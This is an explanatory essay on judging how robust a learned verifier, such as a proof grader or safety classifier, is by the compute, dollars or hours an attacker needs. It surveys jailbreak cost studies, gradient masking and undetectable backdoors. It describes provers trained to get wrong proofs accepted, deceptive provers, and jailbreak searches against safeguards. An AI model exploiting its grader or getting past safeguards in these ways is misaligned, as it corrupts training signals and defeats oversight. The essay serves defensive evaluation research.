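# Attacker compute and defender compute as a measure of how robust a learned verifier is

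## Learned verifiers, attacks on them, and the cost of an attack

A learned verifier is a trained model that accepts or rejects an input. Examples include reward models, which score another model's outputs while it trains, and the safety classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot. Developers use learned verifiers when nobody can write down a rule for what counts as acceptable. For example, a fixed program can check a proof line by line if it is written in a formal language, but most mathematicians write in ordinary prose, which no fixed program can grade. A trained model can grade these proofs, but it will sometimes make mistakes, which matter much more once someone is looking for them.

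*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof verifier of this kind, built at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mathematicians scored sample proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The verifier was trained by reinforcement learning to predict those scores, and received more reward the closer its prediction was to the expert's score. DeepSeek then used the verifier's score as the reward for a second model, which writes proofs. The proofs that the verifier accepts are usually correct, but the second model gets the same reward for a wrong proof that the verifier accepts as for a right one.

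A prover that is rewarded only when the verifier accepts a wrong proof is an adversary searching for an exploit. An exploit differs from an ordinary mistake in that an adversary found the misjudged input by searching for it. A grader that misjudges one wrong proof in a hundred may be good enough for marking homework but easy to exploit for a prover that can try thousands. Researchers have built such provers. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), the prover tries to convince the verifier of a particular answer whether or not it is correct. Verifiers trained against this kind of prover learned to get reliable information from it, while those trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trains a "sneaky" prover to write convincing wrong solutions. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with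 Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives the sneaky prover the correct answer so that it can avoid it, since a valid proof would not be an exploit.

### Attack success rate, and what a budget hides

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of targets on which an attack succeeds within a stated budget. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked language models they had fine-tuned as classifiers, for instance to recognize spam. They counted only inputs that the classifier had judged correctly before the attack, because otherwise a mistake could reflect inability rather than weak robustness. For the proof grader, this means starting with wrong proofs that the grader rejects, letting the prover rework each one, and counting how many are still wrong but now accepted by the grader.

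*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a small test close to this. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the prover, argued for deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions for up to twelve rounds with a smaller verifier, Haiku 4.5. The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defense, the count rose to 18 of 198 (9.1%). The paper notes that these rates cover two particular strategies and does not present them as an upper limit for other provers.

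Attack success rate is measured within a stated budget, and as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out, a success adds one to the count whether it took a single query or the whole budget. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two chat models asked for a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%, even though the second took ten times as many attempts.

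The success rate rises with more attempts even if the attacker learns nothing between them. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that the chance of at least one success is about 1% after one attempt, 60% after 90 and 98% after 400. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report 1% and 98% for the same model. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many evaluations of jailbreaks (inputs that make a chat model comply with a request it was trained to refuse) keep each attack's original search settings, so the rates in one table may come from attacks with quite different budgets.

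Repeated attempts also make it more likely that the judge, the person or model deciding whether an attack worked, will report a false success. If a judge wrongly reports success on 1% of failed attempts, and these errors are independent, there is a 60% chance of at least one false success in 90 attempts, even if none of them fooled the verifier. Chat-model evaluations mostly use another model as the judge. Attacks on a proof grader can be judged more objectively, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on opinion, but someone still has to determine whether the proof is correct. *LeanPRM* (2026), for example, labels a training proof as correct only if a version in Lean, a formal proof language, compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the prose matches it.

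### Four ways to count the cost

Attack cost is the budget an adversary needs to reach a fixed success rate. *TRACE* (2026) uses the simplest estimate, which is the average budget used per target divided by the success rate. If a prover makes an average of 50 attempts per theorem and gets a wrong proof accepted for one theorem in five, the attack cost is 250 attempts per exploit.

Attempts are the easiest unit to count, and they work for any system that answers queries, including one on a company's own servers. But counting attempts leaves out the work behind each one, so an attempt that fills in a ready-made template counts the same as one that requires a long computation before anything is sent.

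Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs, puts those attacks on the same scale. The number of FLOPs an attack uses is called its attack compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried three attacks on the base version of Tulu 3, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, and all three succeeded every time within ten steps. Reaching a 50% success rate took about 9 trillion FLOPs with templates and 59 trillion with an attack that uses the model's gradients. Counting only steps would have missed most of that gap. A FLOP count doesn't depend on which chip the attacker owns, but it leaves out memory, delay, how easily the work splits across machines, and the human work of devising the attack.

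Dollars are closer to what an attacker cares about. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) priced the search for a jailbreak that works on at least 75% of the dangerous requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. The price was about $58 for the chat model Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one in any one field, if one exists. These prices assume that the attacker already has the testers' tools. Even for the same model, they also depend on how sensibly the attacker spends. Skipping a cheap first screening of candidates raises the typical price per field for Grok 4.5 from $164 to $925.

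The cost of an attack can also be measured in hours of human work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests safeguards, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model with a publicly known method, and more than 7 hours to develop a new attack on the later one. Hours capture ingenuity that FLOPs miss, but they depend on the attacker's skill, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. Human hours also measure little of the cost of automated attacks.

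Attackers can also substitute one of these resources for another. In the tests by Timm and colleagues, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on Grok 4.5 met the 75% standard in at least one field. When an experienced tester chose the combinations, 385 of 500 did. The tester's knowledge replaced a lot of search, but the $58 does not include the tester's salary.

Two units of attack cost can diverge widely, as they do for GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues found no jailbreak of this broad kind for it with either method. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI had earlier needed only six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious hacking request in its test. OpenAI updated the safeguards in between, which may explain the difference. Timm and colleagues had also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which a person with six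 hours would surely use.

All these figures are for attacks on chat models. They illustrate the units but are a poor guide to the resources needed to fool a proof grader, because that attacker needs only a changed verdict, not pages of usable instructions.

### Counting FLOPs for a proof grader

Running a model once over a text is a forward pass. It takes about 2 × N × L FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model reads or writes. A backward pass, which computes how each parameter or input affected the result, takes about twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass.

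If a verifier with 4 billion parameters, the size of LeanPRM, reads a theorem and proof of 1,000 tokens and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, it uses 2 × 4 billion × 2,000, or 16 trillion, FLOPs. A prover of the same size uses 8 trillion FLOPs to handle 1,000 tokens, so one attempt takes 24 trillion. If the verifier accepts one wrong proof in a hundred, an exploit takes 100 attempts on average, or 2,400 trillion FLOPs.

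In the accounting of Ehghaghi and colleagues, each step of a gradient-based attack tries 128 small changes to the text and takes about as much compute as 131 forward passes. For a 1,000-token proof, that is roughly 1,050 trillion FLOPs per step, as much as 44 ordinary attempts. Against this verifier, the gradient attack uses less compute than repeated ordinary attempts only if it succeeds within two steps. Against a verifier that lets through one wrong proof in a million, repeated attempts would take as much compute as 23,000 gradient steps, so the gradient attack looks much more attractive. Which attack needs the least compute depends on the verifier, so the compute measured with one attack is at best an upper limit on what a well-informed adversary would need.

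### Access and reuse

Gradient attacks need the model's weights, the numbers set in training. Other attacks need only its replies to queries. Keeping the weights private prevents direct gradient attacks, but an attacker can still prepare an exploit on a similar open model and try it on the closed one. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with a half-billion-parameter model as the stand-in and an 8-billion-parameter model as the target. The attack worked on 15% of requests, and more computation on the stand-in barely helped. Publishing the weights also hurts the defender because, as AISI notes, nobody can patch an open model once other people hold copies.

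Exploits also differ in how often an attacker can use them. Howe and colleagues searched for a new exploit for each input, whereas a universal exploit, like the jailbreaks in the 75% test, works on many inputs. Against the proof grader, a single-input exploit might be a well-hidden gap in one argument, and a universal exploit might be a writing style that gets wrong proofs of almost any theorem accepted. A universal exploit usually costs more to find, partly because the attacker has to check that it is reliable (Timm and colleagues assume 103 test requests for each serious candidate). Reusing it then costs almost nothing, so a $278 jailbreak used for a thousand requests costs about 28 cents per request.

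### What the defender spends

Defense compute is the computation spent on making the verifier robust. Some of it goes into training, where the basic method is adversarial training. The developer attacks the model, adds the successful attacks to its training data with the correct labels, and trains it again. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked examples to a growing pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data.

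The defender's compute also includes the search for those attacks, which can be the larger part of the total. Suppose the defender of the 4-billion-parameter grader wants 10,000 exploits to train on. At 2,400 trillion FLOPs each, the search takes 24 million trillion FLOPs. One training pass over them takes about a fiftieth of that. In July 2026, the trade outlet Forkast reported that OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

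Labeling training data also takes human effort or compute. Shao and colleagues improve their verifier by training it on new proofs that are hard to grade. In the last two rounds of training, they replaced human graders with many passes of the verifier and a second model that checks whether the faults it reports are real. In spot checks, these automated labels agreed well with expert judgment. Still, a proof enters the training data as correct if no pass finds a fault that the second model confirms, so an exploit that fools every pass would teach the verifier to accept similar ones.

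The defender can also use more compute at inference time. The verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. Shao and colleagues use up to 64 readings for the hardest problems.

A defender usually uses compute for training and the search for exploits once for all users, but uses answer-time compute on every proof, honest or not. An attacker needs compute to find each exploit, but may reuse the exploit or share it. It can therefore make sense for a defender to use ten thousand times as much compute as any single attacker, and simply comparing the two totals does not show which side has the advantage.

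Researchers disagree about whether the compute needed to attack a verifier is a good measure of its robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues treat it as the right measure, much as security engineers rate a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. Skeptics reply that it describes only known attacks, and that someone may find one that needs less compute at any time. Howe and colleagues instead look at how fast the compute needed for an attack grows as the defender uses more.

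## The case for measuring robustness by attack cost

Almost any learned verifier will misjudge something, so the existence of an exploit doesn't separate good verifiers from bad ones. With a large enough budget, the attack success rate may not either, but the amount an attacker has to spend still differs between verifiers. Attackers have limited budgets, so a defense is sufficient once breaking it costs more than success is worth. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore think defenders should try to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, rather than impossible.

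We can also compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker stands to gain. Suppose a company pays $100 for each new proof that its automatic grader accepts. If finding an exploit costs $1,000, a thief who can use it only once won't bother. If the company knew only that 5% of attacks on the grader succeed, it could conclude little about whether anyone would try one.

### Work factor and cost to break

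Cryptographers have long measured a cipher's strength by the work needed to break it. An attacker can break a cipher by trying every key, so they don't claim that breaking it is impossible. But with a 128-bit key, this takes about 170 trillion trillion trillion attempts on average, or about 5 trillion years on a machine that tests a billion billion keys per second. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds very little to the computation needed to encrypt a message. Cryptographers calculate this work factor on the assumption that the attacker knows how the cipher works and lacks only the key.

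For many encryption schemes, cryptographers can prove that an attack using little compute would also give an efficient solution to a mathematical problem that people have studied for years without finding one. Nobody has a proof like this for a learned verifier, so the compute needed to attack it has to be estimated from experiments, which give only an upper bound.

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) applied the idea to ordinary software. It defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. At the time, buyers couldn't tell which product was more secure, so software companies gained little by investing in security. Schechter presented the measure at the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security as a way for these companies to compete on security.

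He proposed using rewards to measure the cost to break a product. If a company offers $5,000 for a way into a competitor's product and somebody sells it one, the cost to break that product is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the same exploit. To establish a minimum for its own product, the company offers a fixed reward for every vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. The reward is then the minimum, because anyone who could find another vulnerability for less would profit by reporting it. RSA, for example, offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its encryption system. *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*, by Lie and Satyanarayanan, also bases a measure of security on public challenges. A reward reflects the human skill and labor that a FLOP count leaves out, but it only establishes a minimum if enough capable people know about the offer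 and try.

The figures of $1,000 and $100 are Schechter's own, and he adds that the argument fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A year later, Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out what an exploit is worth to a thief who uses it on one victim after another:

value of the exploit = (s × g − c × f) / d

Here, s is the chance that a theft succeeds, g is the gain from a success, c is the chance of conviction, and f is the punishment in dollars. d is the chance that each use reveals the exploit to the defenders, who then fix the flaw. Dividing by d multiplies the profit from one theft by the expected number of uses before the fix.

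For the proof grader, suppose each wrong proof has an 80% chance of earning the $100, the thief faces no punishment, and each use has a 5% chance of exposing the exploit. The exploit is worth 0.8 × $100 / 0.05, or $1,600, so it makes sense to spend $1,000 finding it. If the company checks more proofs by hand and raises the chance of exposure to 10%, the value falls to $800 and the attack no longer pays, even though the grader is as easy to fool as before. An attack cost of $1,000 can therefore be adequate or inadequate depending on the conditions in which the verifier is used.

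Schechter and Smith also consider a thief who attacks many targets at once, before anyone can issue a fix. The thief is limited by the risk of losing everything, which grows with each target. If each extra $100 proof adds one percentage point to that risk, the thief maximizes expected gain, at about $2,500, by submitting about 50 proofs. Manual checks after payment would not stop this attack.

### Risk-compute curves

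Ehghaghi and colleagues applied the work factor to language models. They tested ten open chat models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten steps per request, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. They used the template and gradient attacks described earlier, and an attack in which a second model rewrites the request after each refusal. Another model with 8 billion parameters judged every reply, and each attack stopped at its first success.

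They then plotted a risk-compute curve for each model and attack. Each point represents a step limit, with average compute per request on the horizontal axis and the share of requests on which the attack has worked on the vertical axis. An attack whose curve rises early needs less compute than one whose curve rises later, even if both curves end at the same height.

Two numbers summarize each curve. One is compute to 50% risk, the average compute per request at the lowest tested step limit where the attack succeeds on at least half of the requests. The tested limits were 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps, so this number changes in jumps.

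Average efficiency is the risk an attacker gains per unit of compute, averaged over the curve. It is useful when an attack never reaches 50%. On one version of Tulu 3, neither the gradient attack nor the rewriting attack reached 50%, but the rewriting attack was seven times as efficient. The printed formula divides the area under the curve by the total compute, which would give an average risk, but the published values are per trillion FLOPs, so they appear to include another division by compute.

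The table gives the compute to 50% risk that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured, in trillions of FLOPs. "Not reached" means not within ten steps.

| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
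| Qwen3, 4 billion, with safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 after preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

The Tulu 3 rows are successive stages in training one model. After supervised fine-tuning, the template attack needed almost six times as much compute, but the later stages, which are mainly meant to improve other qualities, undid more than half of that gain. The success rate shows the same pattern, though, as the attack worked on 50% of requests after fine-tuning and 90% at the end.

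Attack cost and success rate lead to different conclusions about Qwen3, whose safety training consisted of reinforcement learning. This training raised the gradient attack's success rate within ten steps from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model had trained only on attacks in ordinary language, while a gradient search produces strange strings of text. But even on the safety-trained model, the gradient attack takes almost eight times as much compute as the template attack, so an attacker who wants to save compute would use templates. The training raised the compute needed for the template attack by 16%. By Schechter's definition, which counts only the attack that takes the least compute, the training therefore made the model slightly more robust.

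That conclusion depends on the average over all requests. For the safety-trained model, the compute the template attack needs to reach 50% risk varies about fivefold between kinds of harm, with cybercrime needing the least and harassment the most. Someone who wants help with hacking therefore needs less compute than the average. A proof grader could have the same weakness if, for instance, it were much easier to fool in geometry than in algebra.

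"Not reached" also does not mean "safe", because the gradient attack tried only 128 candidate texts in each of ten steps. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the same kind of attack ran for 250 steps with 512 candidates each, which is 100 times as many candidates in total.

### How much of the rise is a higher price per query

From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for the gradient attack and 2.8-fold for the template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger size protects well against gradient attacks but poorly against template attacks. However, the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each query takes about 15 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to fool. Adjusting for this reduces the 20-fold rise to about 1.3-fold.

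The judge complicates this division because it uses about the same compute per reply for every target. With the template attack, the smallest model uses at most about 0.3 trillion FLOPs per reply, or 3 trillion for ten replies, so most of the 8.2 trillion in the table must come from the judge. The judge's exact share is unclear, because the paper gives its input length as about 2,000 tokens, which would take 32 trillion FLOPs per reply, more than the total in the table.

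The judge's compute can be roughly corrected for. If the judge accounts for 8 to 12 of the 20 trillion FLOPs that the gradient attack used on the smallest model, the rest of the attack's compute rose about 30- to 50-fold with model size. That is two to three times the increase in parameters, so the attack needed perhaps two or three times as many steps on the largest model. By the same reasoning, the template attack probably needed about twice as many attempts. The two attacks therefore differ much less in how many more attempts they needed than in how much their total compute rose, which was 20-fold for the gradient attack and 2.8-fold for the template attack. Success rates are separate evidence that size helps more against gradients, since the gradient attack's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, and the template attack's only from 99% to 94%.

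A grader with 15 times as many parameters makes each attack attempt take 15 times as many FLOPs, but its owner also uses 15 times as many FLOPs to grade every honest proof. If attack compute grows only in proportion to the grader's size, the larger grader gives the defender no benefit that a fee per submission wouldn't. A fair comparison between verifiers of different sizes should report the number of attempts alongside the FLOPs. It should also exclude the judge's compute if the attacker doesn't need a judge, since someone who submits a proof they know to be wrong can tell from the grader's verdict whether the attack worked.

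### Cost per success

Comparing a model with and without a defense largely avoids the problem of size. *TRACE* makes this comparison for a defense in which an 8-billion-parameter chat model looks for signs of manipulation and weighs an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation before it replies. The paper's Defense Robustness Index is the attacker's cost per success against the defended model divided by the cost per success against the original. An index of 5 means that the cost per success is five times as high with the defense.

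Against seven attacks that spread a harmful request over a conversation, TRACE lowered the average success rate from 74.9% to 14.5%. It had the highest index of the defenses tested on six of the attacks, with values from 3.1 to 122. On the seventh, a rival defense called STAIR scored higher, at 8.1 to TRACE's 5.2. The indices for different attacks have no common unit, because the paper counts effort in conversation turns for some attacks and in separate attempts, search iterations or rewordings for others. Readers can compare two defenses against the same attack, but an index of 122 on one attack and 3.1 on another doesn't mean the first took 40 times as much money or compute.

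The index of 122 is also imprecise because it rests on only two successful attacks. The test used 120 harmful requests, and the attack's successes fell from 104 (86.7%) to 2 (1.7%). That drop alone multiplies the cost per success by 52, and the rest of the increase comes from the attacker using more effort per request. With one more success, the index would have been about 81. Estimates of attack cost are least certain for the strongest defenses, because those defenses allow the fewest successes.

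A high index is also useless if the defense refuses everything. STAIR complied fully with only 53% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 93% for TRACE. A proof grader that rejects every proof would have an infinite attack cost, so attack cost is meaningful only when reported with the share of correct proofs that the grader rejects.

### Prices in dollars

The prices of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. Timm and colleagues calculated them by dividing the money they spent on each model by the number of jailbreaks that met the 75% standard among their 1,000 random attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18 such jailbreaks and Grok 4.5 had 63.

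A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so they also estimated the expected cost of finding the first. The calculation discounts near-duplicates because a random search is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same trick than one of ten unrelated tricks. The estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no jailbreak for either model.

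FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports a more than hundredfold spread in cost between the models, but the size of the spread depends on which figures we compare. The $14,200 minimum for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is an estimate for a first jailbreak, while the $58 is an average over all the jailbreaks found. If we use first-jailbreak estimates for all the models, the minimum is 69 to 139 times the cost for Grok 4.5. The real gap could be far larger, since nobody knows what the two stronger models would cost to break.

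The prices for attacking the weaker models may be too high. In a hand-checked sample, the automatic evaluators missed 23.6% of the successful replies and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones. If the misses were spread evenly across requests, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

Timm and colleagues expect the adaptive attacks they left out to cost more but work better against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. We therefore can't infer from the $14,200 what an adaptive attacker would pay.

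Attackers who want help from any capable model can choose the one that takes the least compute to break. If Claude Fable 5 takes a lot of compute to break, that protects Anthropic's model, but it doesn't keep the information from an attacker who can get it from Grok 4.5. Attackers usually can't switch targets this way when they face a learned verifier. Someone who wants money from the company in the earlier example has to fool that company's grader, and a weaker grader elsewhere is only useful for practice.

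### What finding nothing implies

If a fraction p of all possible attacks work, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all fail is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. So if all n attacks fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 attacks, that limit is 0.3%.

Timm and colleagues drew their attacks from more than 100 million possible combinations, and 0.3% of those is more than 300,000. They failed to break Claude Fable 5, but a very large number of working jailbreaks could still exist that a random search is unlikely to find.

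The limit also applies only to attacks chosen in the same way. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks met the standard, compared with 46% of those assembled by an experienced tester. The same tester's 500 attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all failed, which suggests a limit of about 0.6% for attacks this tester would assemble, but not for those of a tester with different ideas.

A minimum cost based on zero successes mainly reflects how much searching the testers did, not how strong the defense is. The $14,200 figure appears for every combination of model and field in which the random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology. If a method fails in all n attempts, one can be 95% confident that an attacker using it needs at least n/3 attempts on average, so testers must spend about three times the minimum cost they want to establish.

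To show that a proof grader accepts fewer than one in a million wrong proofs from a given prover, a tester needs 3 million attempts without a success. At the 24 trillion FLOPs per attempt calculated earlier for a 4-billion-parameter grader and prover, that takes 72 million trillion FLOPs. Forecasting from smaller samples would take less compute, but it requires assumptions about how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts.

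### From attacker effort to a risk estimate

A developer can't tell from an attack cost alone whether a system is safe enough to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer could use one in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Testers first measure how much time users would need to find holes in an AI assistant's safeguards. An "uplift model" then converts that time into risk.

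The model starts with the harm that people could cause without the assistant, based on how long it would take them and how much time novices are willing to spend. The developer then estimates the risk from an assistant without safeguards, and uses the test results to estimate how much the safeguards reduce it. The output is the difference between the risk with the safeguarded assistant and the risk without any assistant.

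As an invented example, suppose that a harmful project takes 200 hours without AI and that 10 people a year would persist that long. An unprotected assistant cuts the time to 50 hours, and 100 people would persist. If safeguards add 100 hours of searching for a jailbreak, the project takes 150 hours, and perhaps 20 people would persist. The safeguarded assistant then adds 10 successful projects a year, compared with 90 for the unprotected one. A tester could not calculate this from an attack's success rate alone.

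Testing safeguards doesn't reveal how many people are willing to spend 150 hours on an attack, and that number matters as much as the 100 hours that the testers measured. Schechter and Smith avoided part of this problem by modeling only thieves, who give up when they expect to lose money. They explicitly excluded terrorists, who may attack even at a loss. The case for measuring robustness by attack cost is therefore stronger when the attacker is cheating a proof grader for $100 than when the attacker is seeking a biological weapon.

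The calculation also assumes that everyone has to find their own jailbreak. If one person spends the 100 hours and posts the result online, the project takes everyone else 50 hours again, and the number who persist returns to 100 until the developer fixes the flaw. A developer that relies on attack cost in a safety case therefore needs to know how quickly exploits spread and how quickly it can fix the flaws they use.

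## The case that attack cost reflects only known attacks

The true cost of attacking a verifier is the least that any possible attack would need to reach a given success rate. Testers can only run the attacks they know, so they measure the least that any of those needed:

true cost = minimum over all possible attacks ≤ minimum over the attacks tested = measured cost

One better attack lowers the measured cost at once, even though nothing about the verifier has changed.

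The argument for deterrence needs a lower bound on the cost of an exploit, but testers can establish only an upper bound, which can prove that a verifier is weak but not that it is strong. In the earlier example, a thief leaves the company's grader alone because an exploit costs $1,000 and earns $100. But a tester who finds an exploit for $1,000 has shown only that the cost is at most $1,000, and the thief would profit if an untried attack could find one for $10.

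The measurements by Ehghaghi and colleagues illustrate how loose the bound can be. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, their gradient attack took more than 17 times as much compute to reach 50% risk as their template attack. If they had run only the gradient attack, their estimate would have been at least 17 times too high. Its 95% confidence interval is narrow, about 385 to 414 trillion FLOPs, but it covers only random variation between repeats of the same attack and does not account for this error. The choice of attack can also change how models rank. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is more robust than this Qwen2.5 model under the gradient attack, but slightly less robust under the other two.

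Testers can't rule out unknown attacks by checking every input. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that it is generally intractable to verify that no small change to an image would alter a classifier's answer, so researchers run attacks and accept an upper bound on robustness. A proof grader also has too many possible inputs to check. With 100,000 possible tokens at each position, there are 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that one working attack is enough to show that a defense fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

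### Hiding exploits without removing them

A defense can raise the measured attack compute while leaving every exploit in place. A gradient attack computes which small change to the input would push the model furthest toward a wrong verdict, makes that change and repeats. Suppose a grader gives a wrong proof a score of 0.31, and changing one word raises the score to 0.34, so the attacker knows the change helped. If the grader rounds its scores to the nearest half, both versions score 0.5 and the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. The exploit a few changes away still exists, but this attack can no longer move toward it. However, an attacker who has the weights can ignore the rounding and read the original score.

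Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues found three common causes: steps such as rounding that have no useful gradient, randomness in the model, and long chains of computation in which the gradient becomes extremely small or large. A proof grader that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict may have all three, since it picks each token from a fixed list, often at random, and feeds it into the next step. Gradient attacks on it could therefore take a lot of compute even if nobody had tried to make it robust.

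Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses for image classifiers from the 2018 ICLR conference, all said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks designed around the masking defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the original papers' limits on image changes. Four of the seven, tested on their own, had 0% accuracy under attack. An adversarially trained classifier with no sign of masking kept 47% accuracy, although such training gives only limited protection against other types of image change.

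*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) uses "obscurity" for exploits that exist but that the test attack doesn't find. One model in the paper lost almost no accuracy when attacked with exploits prepared on a stand-in model, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%. Chat models have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they face, bypassed 12 recent defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

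*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls it "nontrivial" to tell whether a defense has removed exploits or only made them harder to find. Someone who measures robustness by attacker compute could accept a defense that only makes exploits harder to find, if it did so for every search method. Gradient masking does so only for the method that the tester happened to use.

### Testing the attack as well as the defense

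Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is underperforming. Two of them are that an attack with full access to the model does worse than one without it, and that a larger budget doesn't bring more successes. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the gradient attack worked on 36% of requests, while the template attack, which needs no access to the weights, worked on 86%. This looks like the first sign, but it isn't conclusive because the two attacks search different sets of inputs. The gradient attack only adds a short string to a request, while templates can recast all of it.

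A defense can also pass all the checks for gradient masking and still depend on it, because the checks don't cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn of this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, a study of image classifiers that add random noise.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) suggests a more direct check, which is to modify the defense so that it is certain to contain exploits and then run the original attack on it. If the attack finds none, its failure on the real defense is no evidence of robustness. The owner of a proof grader could similarly train a copy to accept wrong proofs with a particular kind of gap and run the attack on it. An attack that finds the planted weakness has passed a useful test, but it may still miss other kinds.

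Some weaknesses may be undetectable by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoored models that perform as well as the originals on ordinary inputs but behave differently on a sparse set of others. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), detecting these backdoors is as hard as breaking modern encryption, although the mathematical results cover relatively simple models. If no practical test can tell a backdoored grader from a clean one, testers will measure the same attack cost for both, even though a contractor who planted the backdoor would need only one attempt to exploit it.

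### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers' estimates of the compute needed for an attack are also upper bounds. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, and mathematicians have repeatedly found faster ways to do it. These estimates still deserve more trust than those for learned verifiers, because a proof called a reduction shows that any efficient attack on a scheme would also give an efficient way to solve a problem such as factoring. Researchers have tried publicly for decades to solve the best-known of these problems efficiently, and their failure is evidence that the schemes are also hard to break.

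Each training run of a learned verifier produces new weights, possibly with new weaknesses, so years of failed attacks on one proof grader are little evidence that its successor is robust. The grader's owner also has no equivalent of lengthening a cryptographic key when someone finds a better attack.

An attacker with unlimited compute could still try every key, so these schemes are secure only because the search takes too long. Since 2018, theorists have asked whether a classifier could be protected the same way.

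### What theory says about robustness based on hard computation

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves that in some settings, a classifier can't rely on limits to the attacker's compute for robustness. The proof assumes that each input has n independent components, that the attacker can change only a limited number of them, and that the classifier already errs on a fixed share of ordinary inputs. An attacker can then cause an error on almost any input by changing roughly √n components, and can find those changes in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

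Coin flips show why so few changes are enough. Among 10,000 fair flips, the number of heads exceeds 5,116 about 1% of the time. If a classifier errs on exactly those sequences, an attacker who starts from a typical sequence with 5,000 heads needs to change only 117 tails to heads, or 1.2% of the flips. Earlier work had shown that errors are this close to almost every input, whatever pattern the errors follow. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed that an attacker can find them without unlimited compute.

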